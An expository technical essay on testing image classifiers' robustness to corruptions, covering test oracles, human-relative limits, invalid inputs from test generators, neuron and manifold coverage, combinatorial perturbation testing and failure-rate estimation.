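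Ordinary functions often reject meaningless inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square root function, which should raise an error when it receives a negative number. An animal classifier, by contrast, accepts a picture of a car and labels it as an animal. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image may look unrealistic, and its correct label may differ from the original. For example, a perturbation can turn a handwritten 5 into a clear 6. A test oracle that still expects "5" would then count the correct answer, "6", as a failure.

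A corrupted photograph's label can remain true of the scene even when nobody can find the labelled object in the image, as with a pedestrian hidden by thick fog. This case matters to the operator of a driverless car, but a better classifier may not help, because the image may no longer contain the information needed to detect the pedestrian. When comparing classifiers, it seems best to report results on such images separately.

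### The true label or the classifier's own answer

A tester can compare the classifier's answer with the true label, or with the classifier's own answer on the seed image. Here is how two classifiers might label a photograph of a dog and three foggy copies of it:

| Image | True label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed image | dog | wolf | dog |
| Light fog | dog | wolf | dog |
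| Medium fog | dog | wolf | dog |
| Heavy fog | dog | wolf | wolf |
| Failures against the true label | | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Failures against its own first answer | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Classifier A is wrong every time but always in the same way, so it passes the own-answer oracle and ranks above B.

The own-answer oracle is still useful because it needs no labels, so a tester can run it on thousands of pictures from a customer's camera. Its results also limit how far accuracy on the perturbed images can differ from accuracy on the clean ones. As long as the true labels survive the perturbation, each changed answer can add or remove at most one correct answer. If a classifier is right on 80% of clean images and changes 5% of its answers in fog, its accuracy in fog must lie between 75% and 85%.

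### ImageNet-P and flip probability

ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published with ImageNet-C, is the best-known suite built on the own-answer oracle. It turns each ImageNet validation image into ten short sequences of more than 30 frames each, one for each perturbation: two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways shifts, rotation, tilt and scale. In a shift sequence, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame. The steps are so small that the object stays easy to recognise, which largely avoids the problem of lost labels.

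The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier changes its answer. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = (number of neighbouring frames with different answers) / (m × (n − 1))

Suppose a classifier labels one five-frame sequence dog, dog, wolf, dog, dog and another cat, cat, cat, cat, cat. Its answer changes at 2 of the 8 steps between frames, so its flip probability is 25%. In the noise sequences, each frame's noise is generated independently of the previous frame, so the suite compares every noisy frame with the clean first one.

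ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences, so it changed its answer four or five times over 30 steps as the object gradually changed size. AlexNet, the older baseline classifier, changed its answer at 23.5% of steps. Even with one-pixel shifts, ResNet-18 changed its answer about 7% of the time, judging by its published score relative to AlexNet.

Flip probability counts changes in the prediction rather than errors, so a classifier that is wrong more often can get a better score. A classifier that switches from "dog" to "wolf" at the second of 31 frames and never switches back has a flip probability of 1/30, or 3.3%, although it is wrong on 30 frames. One that is wrong on only a single frame in the middle has two flips and scores 6.7%. The measure therefore suits users who want stable predictions more than users who need correct ones.

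The choice of oracle can also change how classifiers rank. Relative to AlexNet, VGG-19, an older classifier, had a higher mean corruption error than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9% against 84.7%), but its predictions flipped less often on ImageNet-P (66.9% against 72.8%). The two suites use different image changes as well as different oracles, so the oracle may not be the only reason.

### Letting people set the limit

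Tests that use stronger damage need a limit on how much is fair. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets that limit through experiments with people, and requires a classifier to cope with any change that does not affect human performance.

A corruption's parameter is a poor scale for this purpose, because the same brightening that rescues a dark photograph can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues instead measure the visual change, written Δv, in each altered image. They start from visual information fidelity (VIF), a standard measure that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and set

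Δv = 1 − VIF

Δv is 0 if the change is too faint to see or improves the picture, and 1 if no visual information is left. The measure works for noise, blur, and changes in colour or contrast, but not for rotations or shifts.

To choose the corruptions, they took 50 image changes from two software libraries and used the CV-HAZOP checklist to select those that could create a hazard. From these, they kept the ones with a continuous range of strengths, then narrowed them to one for each type of hazard, which left eight.

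About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each one showed a car. A burst of visual noise followed each image to stop them from studying its afterimage. For each corruption, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000 answers across all corruptions. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

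The team sorted the altered images by Δv, divided them into intervals, and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to find where people started to do significantly worse than on the originals. Suppose people are right on 95% of originals. If they get 92 of 100 right in some interval, chance alone would produce a result that low about 13% of the time, so the interval still counts as tolerated. If they get only 88 right, the probability is about 0.4%, and the tolerated range ends there. The team repeated the procedure for consistency, which is how often people gave the same answer to the altered image as to the original.

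| Corruption | Δv up to which accuracy holds | Δv up to which answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People can still spot a car when blur has removed nearly all the visual detail, but that is an easy task. The same blur would probably stop them from telling two breeds of terrier apart, so testers cannot simply apply these limits to a suite with 1,000 fine-grained classes. The limits also depend on the images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, the limit for JPEG compression was 0.60. The contrast figures look unreliable, since accuracy dropped before consistency on CIFAR-10 but after it on ImageNet. Small experiments also tend to set the limit too high, because a real drop may not reach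 statistical significance with few answers.

### Two requirements and 13 classifiers

Hu and colleagues turn the limits into two requirements, one for each oracle. Correctness-preservation requires the classifier to be at least as accurate on images within the tolerated range as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to keep its original answers at least as often across the tolerated range as on barely altered images. Only correctness-preservation needs true labels. Both requirements are relative, so a classifier that is right on a third of clean photographs can meet correctness-preservation by being right on a third of the altered ones.

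To check a classifier, the method draws many batches of images at random with replacement and damages each image within the tolerated range. It then calculates the average drop in accuracy, d, and the drop's standard deviation across batches, s. The classifier passes with 95% confidence if

d + 1.645 × s ≤ 0

With 200 batches of 50 images under Gaussian noise, the classifier ResNet50 had d = 0.0045 and s = 0.0061. It failed the first requirement, with 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, and the second, with 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

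None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence. However, the rule is so strict that a classifier fails even if its accuracy does not drop, because s is above zero. With the same spread between batches, ResNet50 would have had to do one percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.5% of the clean ones. A buyer would learn more from the size of the drop, or from a rule that allows a small one, such as half a percentage point.

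The drops in accuracy ranged from under half a percentage point for most classifiers on ImageNet photographs to 8 points for one CIFAR-10 classifier under reduced contrast. The two requirements also ranked classifiers differently. Under JPEG compression, a classifier called RLATAugMixNoJSD came second of seven both on the standard CIFAR-10 corruption suite and on correctness-preservation, but last on prediction-preservation, where it kept only 93.7% of its answers against a target of 99.9%.

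### Measuring the whole range

A single limit separates fair test images from worthless ones even when they differ only slightly in damage. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, members of the same group (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later dropped the limit and measured performance at every level of damage. They plotted accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy if every level of visual change is equally likely. They did the same for consistency.

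They collected about 70,000 answers on damaged images, covering 14 corruptions, from 7,718 people. Participants again had 200 milliseconds, but now chose among 16 everyday categories. The team compared the human curves with those of 21 classifiers, using two scores:

- The human-relative score (HMRI) is 1 minus the area by which people lead the classifier, divided by the area under the human curve. It equals 1 if people never lead.
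- The superiority score (MRSI) is the area by which the classifier leads people, divided by the area under the classifier's curve.

Suppose people are right 90% of the time over the first four-fifths of the range and 40% over the last fifth, while a classifier is right 80% of the time over the first part and 50% over the last. The areas are 0.80 for people and 0.74 for the classifier. People lead over the first part by an area of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the first score is 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.90. The classifier leads over the last part by an area of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the second score is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

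Under Gaussian noise, no classifier reached 1 on accuracy, and only three of the 21 did on consistency. Those three were more accurate than people when Δv was above 0.85, where the noise hides most of what a person needs. The classifiers can still recover the label there even though people can no longer confirm it, so limiting tests to images that people can recognise would exclude usable tests. The gap between people and classifiers was largest for blur. On frosted-glass blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57 relative to people, and 0.77 after extra training on images with this kind of damage.

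Shen and colleagues also found a way to save money on human experiments. People's curves for four kinds of noise did not differ significantly, and neither did their curves for five kinds of blur, so one set of human answers can serve a whole group. A tester still has to run the classifier on each corruption, because classifiers' performance did differ between similar corruptions. Most performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise.

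### Why false failures pile up

If a perturbation changes the correct label of even a few images, it can distort the failure rate, and the share of false failures grows as the classifier improves. Suppose the perturbation changes the object in 20 of 1,000 test images, and a classifier misclassifies 5% of the other 980. If it correctly recognises the new object in all 20, the suite records 49 + 20 = 69 failures, and 29% of them are false. A classifier that also recognises those 20 but misclassifies only 1% of the 980 has about 30 recorded failures, and two-thirds of them are false.

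Automatic test generators make the problem worse because many of them keep altering an image until the classifier changes its answer, which they can do by changing the object itself. Riccio and Tonella ran five such tools on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, always starting from a 5. They showed each resulting image to two of their 220 human assessors and excluded images if the two disagreed about validity.

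| Generator | Handwritten digits: valid | Of these, label kept | House numbers: valid | Of these, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, DeepJanus bends the digit's outline, and the other two tools use a generative model. Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. The classifier may well have been right about the other 91%.

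Software can do part of the checking. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators, both based on a network that learns to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images. If the network rebuilds a test image badly, the validator rejects the image as unfamiliar. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including patchworks in which people saw no object. Because they check only whether an image is unfamiliar, they cannot detect that a 5 has become a 6.

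Newer generative models draw better pictures without solving this problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested three kinds, including Stable Diffusion, which draws images from written descriptions. Their search makes small random changes to the list of numbers from which the model draws a picture, keeps the versions that make the classifier least sure of the expected label, and repeats this up to 250 times. With 364 assessors, again two per image, they obtained these results for Stable Diffusion at the larger of two step sizes:

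| Subject | Recorded failures | Valid according to both assessors | Valid with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only 162 of the 429 recorded failures (38%) were valid images that had kept their label. For teddy bears, 94% of the images were valid, but only 56% of those still showed a teddy bear. For house numbers, smaller steps raised the share of failures that were valid and kept their label from 4 of 95 to 15 of 66.

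A tool can also score well by producing invalid images. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four generators on ImageNet. Sinvad made the classifier fail on 100% of the images, compared with 42.6% for the next tool, but it did so with invalid images, some of them plain black. Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools which find more failures tend to produce less natural images. Their ImageNet figures broadly fit this, but on handwritten digits AdvGAN found the most failures and also made the most natural images. They measured naturalness with LPIPS, the network-based measure of image difference, rather than with human assessors, so their figures do not show how many images still matched their original labels.

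Checking every image by hand takes a lot of work, but a tester can start with the recorded failures, since only those can include false failures. If people reject an image, the tester should remove it for every classifier in the comparison, so that all of them are still tested on the same images.

### Changes that also sway people

A small norm ball does not guarantee that the label survives. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to resist adversarial attacks, which search the ball for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The attacks could change each number in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8 steps of the 8-bit scale. The classifier stayed correct on 74% of the attacked images, a record at the time. From a small human study, they estimated that people would agree with the original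 label on only about 90% of the attacked images. The attack had altered the rest so that their original labels no longer fitted.

A classifier with human-level vision would therefore score about 90% on this test, and one that scored 100% would give some answers that people reject. Attacks on classifiers trained to resist them seem especially likely to mislead people, probably because these classifiers rely on features closer to those people use.

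Even weaker attacks can slightly influence human judgement. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants viewed two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. An attack had pushed one copy towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps, people asked which copy looked more like a cat chose the one pushed towards "cat" 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to design the attack chose that copy 85.3% of the time. Participants typically felt that their choice was arbitrary, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

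An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020), found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for details such as the answer options. The later experiments guarded against some of these problems. In one of them, people saw the same pair of images but chose differently depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. A general dislike of the more distorted image cannot explain this result.

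A shift of two percentage points in a forced choice does not make the original label wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues report that people made few errors classifying single images, even when the images were changed by up to 16 steps. At 32 steps, with unlimited time, people confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of attacked images, compared with 8.9% when the same pattern was turned upside down, which removed most of its effect on networks.

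When people judge whether the correct label still applies, an attack may push them towards the same wrong answer as the classifier, so that the tester dismisses a real failure as a change that made the label invalid. Applying the same pattern upside down is a simple control. If assessors reject the label equally often with either version, the distortion has probably just hidden the object. If they reject it mainly with the original pattern, the attack itself is affecting them. Assessors should also be free to answer "none of these" or "can't tell", because a forced choice between two labels records even a vague impression as a definite answer.

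## Judging how much of the input space a suite covers

Ballista's team listed its test values and ran every combination of them, or a large sample, so it could state how complete its suite was. A collection of corrupted photographs has no such list to compare it with. Counting the images doesn't show how thorough a suite is, because one suite of 10,000 may consist of near-identical daytime streets and another of varied scenes. A tester would like to know which is more thorough before using either to rank classifiers. Researchers have tried to measure coverage from the classifier's internal activity, from the images themselves, and from the combinations of perturbations.

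### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. If a statement never runs, the tests cannot expose a bug in it. Code coverage works badly for neural networks because they run the same code on almost every image and store what they have learned in numerical weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks tested while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

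A neuron is a small computing unit that combines several numbers into one output. Pei and colleagues call it activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, and define

neuron coverage = (neurons activated by at least one test) / (all neurons)

Their printed formula uses "for all" tests where it should use "at least one", which would give a quite different figure. *RobOT* (2021) states the condition correctly.

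A toy network with four neurons receives an image of two pixels, a and b. Each neuron calculates the expression at the top of its column and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative.

| Test image (a, b) | a − b | b − a | a + b − 1 | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

With t = 0, the first image activates two of the four neurons, so coverage is 50%. The second image raises it to 75% and the third to 100%. With t = 0.5, the same three images reach only 75%, because the third neuron never exceeds 0.1. At t = 0, full coverage took only three of the 65,536 images that two 8-bit pixels allow. No further test can raise coverage, even if it exposes a new failure.

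DeepXplore also generates tests. It starts from an image that several networks label alike and changes it step by step until one network disagrees with the others, while trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The disagreement serves as the oracle. The resulting images had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly chosen ones. Pei and colleagues warn that high coverage alone may not expose many errors.

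### Finer variants

Since a few images can activate most neurons, later researchers looked for measures that are harder to satisfy. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training images and divides that range into k equal sections. The k-multisection coverage is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 2 and k is 4, outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 reach the first and last sections, so that neuron's coverage is 50%.

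An output of 2.3 would fall outside the range. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of the range, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the top. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of a standard test set on LeNet-4, a small network for classifying handwritten digits, then measured it again after adding an equal number of adversarial images.

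| Measure | 10,000 ordinary images | With 10,000 adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong neuron activation | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Top-1 | 62.2% | 66.2% |

They argue that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects, because the added images expose errors and also raise coverage. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the second suite is twice as large, and adding 10,000 ordinary images would also have raised coverage somewhat. The attack also found its failures without using coverage.

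*DeepGini* (2019) points out that individual images almost all have the same k-multisection coverage, since each usually reaches exactly one section per neuron. The measure can therefore be used to compare whole suites but not to pick out promising images.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The most direct test is to look for failures with and without coverage as a guide. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, did this with YOLOv3, a detector they trained to find people in crowds. They altered photographs with either ordinary changes, such as dimming, blurring and shifting, or an adversarial attack. An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell to at most 60% of its value on the original, or 30% in a stricter version. For some of the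 detectors, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original.

They then added the bugs to the training data, retrained the detector and measured how much it improved over the original. If using coverage leads to more informative failures, detectors retrained on them should improve more.

| Bugs used for retraining | Tested on | Improvement, coverage required | Improvement, coverage ignored |
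|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | Clean images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary changes | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial changes | Clean images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Requiring coverage helped in only one of the six comparisons, and by less than half a point. This is not enough evidence to conclude that coverage does harm, because each figure in the last column averages only two detectors, and the two behind the 63.5% differed by ten points (58.3% and 68.6%).

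Another result in the same paper casts more doubt on using neuron coverage to compare suites. The original detector's average precision was 43.5% on clean photographs and 25.3% on corrupted ones, so the corrupted set was the harder test. Yet at a threshold of 0.25, the corrupted set activated 63.7% of the neurons and the clean set 64.8%, so the corrupted set would count as slightly less thorough by this measure.

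Earlier studies of classifiers had also criticised coverage. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues that found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images misclassified. Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks and found that high coverage was not associated with robustness, although the coverage measures correlated with one another. Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer failures when they took coverage into account. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that prioritising test images by coverage is neither effective nor efficient.

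Supporters of coverage have mostly responded with stricter measures. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts a rule from aviation software to require tests that show how neurons in one layer affect neurons in the next, and proves that one of its measures is stricter than neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys many others, which count clusters of similar activity, combinations of neurons within a layer, or paths through several layers. These measures do not reach 100% after a few images, but that is not evidence that they find more failures.

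Neuron coverage also depends on the classifier as well as the suite, which is a problem for anyone building a ranking. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two equally accurate networks with different types of neuron. Sigmoid neurons always output a number above 0, so with t = 0 a single image gives nearly 100% coverage. Tanh neurons output numbers between −1 and 1, so the same image gives much less coverage and the same suite appears less thorough.

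### Coverage of the images themselves

Byun and colleagues propose measuring the inputs instead, so that a suite's coverage doesn't depend on which classifier it tests. Counting pixel values would be unworkable, so they rely on the idea that realistic images occupy a tiny, smoothly varying part of the space of all images, called a manifold. A handwritten digit, for example, can be described fairly well by its shape, slant and thickness rather than by its 784 pixels.

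A variational autoencoder learns such a description from examples. It has an encoder, which reduces an image to d numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. Byun and colleagues divide each of the d numbers into k ranges that contain equal shares of the training images. This makes k^d cells, and

manifold combination coverage = (cells containing at least one test image) / k^d

In one example with d = 2 and k = 10, a set of 45 handwritten digits fell into 34 of the 100 cells, giving 34% coverage. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left out all the 2s and 6s. When they ran the decoder on the empty cells, it produced 2s and 6s, along with an unusual style of 0 that the suite also lacked. Testers can take hints from these images about what to add, which they can't do with an inactive neuron.

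The coverage percentage means little on its own. In the main experiments d was 7 and k was 5 or 6, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells, so a suite of 10,000 images can reach at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only between suites of similar size measured with the same encoder and cells. Some cells may also match no realistic image, because the ranges are balanced for each number separately and not for their combinations.

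To compare measures of thoroughness, Byun and colleagues propose three criteria:

- Failure-revealing effectiveness is the share of a suite's tests that fail.
- Semantic balance is 1 minus a standard measure of the difference between the suite's mix of labels and that of the training data. It equals 1 if the mixes are identical.
- Retraining efficacy is the network's performance after its developers add the suite to the training data.

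They built suites by going through a large pool of images in random order and keeping each image that raised coverage, up to a fixed limit. The pools for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs included corrupted images. A third task was to predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. The next table gives the failure-revealing effectiveness for one network type, ResNet-32. It includes suites chosen by "surprise", which is how far a network's internal activity on an image lies from its activity on the training images. It also includes suites made up of the images on which the network is least certain.

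| Task | Random choice | Manifold coverage (k = 6) | Surprise | Least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.0% | 7.6% | 26.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 43.3% |
| Steering | 17.1% | 40.0% | not tested | 55.7% |

Manifold coverage did worse than random choice on digits, about the same on CIFAR-10 and much better on steering, where the test images came from different drives than the training images. Its clearest advantage was in semantic balance, which rose on the steering task from 0.64 for random suites to between 0.76 and 0.81. Retraining produced only small differences, and no method was consistently best. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that most neuron-based measures were not consistently better than random choice, and that prioritising uncertain images achieves much of what people hope coverage will do.

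They still defend coverage, arguing that sorting images by uncertainty requires a surplus of images to choose from and does not measure the quality of the finished suite. Ranking classifiers gives an even stronger reason to avoid uncertainty, because a fair mix of images then matters more than a high share of failures. If a tester picks the images that classifier A is least certain about, a comparison with classifier B on those images is biased against A.

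The decoder can also fill gaps with new images. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020), the tester gives the decoder a label and the decoder generates a matching image. But an image generated between the regions for 4 and 9 may look like both, so people still have to check the labels. Manifold coverage is probably better at detecting a missing kind of object than a missing kind of damage, because an encoder trained on clean photographs may place a noisy photograph of a dog in the same cell as the clean one, or in an arbitrary cell.

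### Combinations of perturbations

Damage is easier to count directly, because the tester chose the perturbations and their strengths. Real photographs often combine several kinds of damage, such as fog, motion blur and compression. Testing perturbations in combination is the nearest equivalent to Ballista's combinations of arguments. With ten perturbations at five strengths each, and ignoring the order in which they are applied, each seed image needs 50 tests for single perturbations, 1,125 for pairs and 15,000 for triples.

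| Perturbations applied together | Ways to choose them | Strength settings for each choice | Tests per seed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 5² = 25 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 120 | 5³ = 125 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 210 | 5⁴ = 625 | 131,250 |

Each of the ten perturbations can be off or at one of five strengths, so allowing any number of them at once gives 6^10, or about 60 million, settings. With 1,000 seed images and a classifier that processes 1,000 images per second, testing all the pairs would take about 19 minutes, the triples just over four hours, and the full set nearly two years.

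These counts are for perturbations applied in a fixed order. Order matters because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise, while noise added after blurring stays sharp. Allowing all six orders of three perturbations would turn 15,000 triples into 90,000. A sensible fixed order is the one in which the perturbations would affect a real photograph, with fog first, then lens blur, sensor noise and compression.

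Testers of ordinary software reduce such numbers with a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. With three perturbations at six levels each, counting "off" as a level, 36 tests can cover every pair, compared with 216 for all combinations. Covering arrays work less well for images, because a typical test in an array for ten perturbations would switch on about eight of them, leaving few photographs recognisable. To learn about pairs, it is usually better to test each pair with all other perturbations off, which takes 1,125 tests.

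### Predicting the larger combinations

TestifAI predicts the results of most larger combinations of perturbations instead of running them. In *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a test is one setting of all the perturbations, and its score is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at that setting. If perturbations act independently, their scores multiply, so separate scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 predict 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together. *TESTIFAI* suggests checking the independence assumption on pairs of perturbations with a chi-squared test, which shows whether predicted and measured scores differ by more than chance would explain.

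Multiplying the raw accuracy scores for two perturbations is a safe way to predict accuracy under both only when clean accuracy is close to 100%. One network in the experiments scored 82.2% on unaltered images. Two harmless perturbations would each leave it at 82.2%, but multiplying those scores would give a prediction of 67.6% for the pair. Dividing each score by clean accuracy before multiplying avoids counting the same errors twice.

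Because perturbations often interact, TestifAI tests each perturbation alone and every pair instead of relying on the product, then trains a random forest on the results. A random forest averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts settings by questions such as "is blur above 2?". The forest estimates the score of any setting, including those with three or four perturbations. Users can then get the average score over a region, such as all settings with strong blur and at least moderate noise.

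The main experiments used three perturbations at six levels each, including zero, which gives 216 settings. TestifAI ran the 91 settings with at most two perturbations and predicted the 125 that combined all three, which saved 58% of the model runs. It also processed the images in batches of 100 and stopped once the score had settled, which raised the saving to 62–83% on the four image tasks. Arif and colleagues summarise this as 60–80% fewer runs with an aggregate error below 7%.

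Errors were larger than average where the damage was worst. In the region where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, which contained only predicted settings, the error reached 0.109, or about 11 percentage points. A forest can only average the scores in its training data, so it cannot predict that a triple will be worse than the worst pair. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of measured triples improves the predictions. With errors this large, the predicted scores cannot reliably rank two classifiers a few points apart, but a tester can use them to choose which combinations to run in full.

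Some combinations of perturbations ruin the image. TestifAI can use the same method to predict an image quality score, so users can exclude settings below a chosen quality. Adding up the severities is a poor substitute for this score. In one example, two versions of an image each had severities totalling 10, but the one with four perturbations looked closer to a normal photograph than the one with three. The quality score isn't fully reliable either, since some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not.

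### Searching for the most telling combinations

A tester may care less about the average over all combinations than about those that cause many errors while barely changing the image. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for them. It scores every setting on the loss of accuracy it causes and on how closely the altered images resemble the originals. For example:

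| Setting | Loss of accuracy | Similarity to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 0.8 |
| B | 20 points | 0.7 |
| C | 50 points | 0.5 |

A beats B on both measures, so B can be dropped. Neither A nor C beats the other on both, so A and C stay. TESTNAV searches for the settings that no other setting beats on both measures, which form the Pareto front.

The tool uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. It runs 110 random settings, mixes and slightly alters the better ones to make new settings, and runs those. It then keeps the best 110, favouring ones that differ from the rest, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

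To check the search, Arif and colleagues ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 settings of four perturbations on each of four tasks. On the photograph task, which used speckle noise, frosted-glass blur, brightness and pixelation, the front had 27 settings. Only 9 of them used a single perturbation, so a suite like ImageNet-C would have missed the other 18. With a different similarity measure, the front again had 27 settings, but only 4 used a single perturbation. The choice of similarity measure therefore partly determines which failures count as telling.

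TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the other search methods that found it. But it still ran between 35.8% and 89.3% of all settings, so on some tasks it saved little compared with running them all. It was the most efficient method for photographs, while simpler searches did better on some of the text and programming tasks.

In the same experiment, Arif and colleagues also ran searches on the photographs with only neuron coverage or a related measure as a guide. The search guided by k-multisection coverage found 90% of the front under one measure of similarity and 99.3% under the other, where it equalled TESTNAV. Top-k coverage led to only about half of the front under the first measure. Some forms of coverage can evidently guide a search well, even though a high coverage figure does not show that a suite is good.

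### What a coverage figure can mean

Every coverage figure is a share of a list that somebody drew up, whether of neurons, cells or settings. A suite that runs all 1,125 pairs has complete pair coverage, yet those pairs are about 0.002% of the 60 million possible settings. The figure also leaves out strengths between the five levels and any hazard missing from the ten perturbations. A suite can therefore reach 100% without testing raindrops on the lens if nobody thought to list them.

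A list of gaps is more useful to publish than a single coverage percentage because gaps are easier to interpret. An untested pair of perturbations, or a cell with no test images, is something the tester has definitely not examined and can decide to add. For pairs, a ten-by-ten grid showing the number of test images in each square is enough.

The percentage of cells covered also doesn't reflect how often each kind of image occurs in use. Suppose a suite covers 60 of 100 cells, and the tester has 10,000 unlabelled pictures from the camera that the classifier will work with. If 9,300 of those pictures fall in the covered cells, the suite includes images similar to 93% of the camera's pictures. If only 4,000 do, the suite represents the camera's pictures poorly, although its cell coverage is still 60%. Even when the suite covers 93% of the pictures, a cell counts as covered after one test, which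 provides very little evidence of how often the classifier fails on other images in that cell.

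## Estimating a failure rate by random sampling

To estimate how often a classifier fails across a cell or norm ball, a tester draws many images at random from that cell or ball and counts the failures. The tester must first define the failure rate in a way that doesn't depend on listing every image.

### The failure rate as an integral

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the rate with two ingredients besides the classifier. One is the input model, written p(x) for an image x. The other is a score s(x), which is negative when the classifier is right and 0 or higher when it fails. A classifier calculates a number for each label and returns the label with the highest number, so a natural score is

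s(x) = (highest number among the wrong labels) − (number for the correct label)

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog 7.1 for "dog" and 4.6 for "wolf", its closest rival. The score is −2.5. With fog added, "dog" falls to 5.0 and "wolf" rises to 5.3, so the score is 0.3 and the test fails. The failure rate is

F = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

where X is an image drawn from the input model, and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of all the failing images. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − F.

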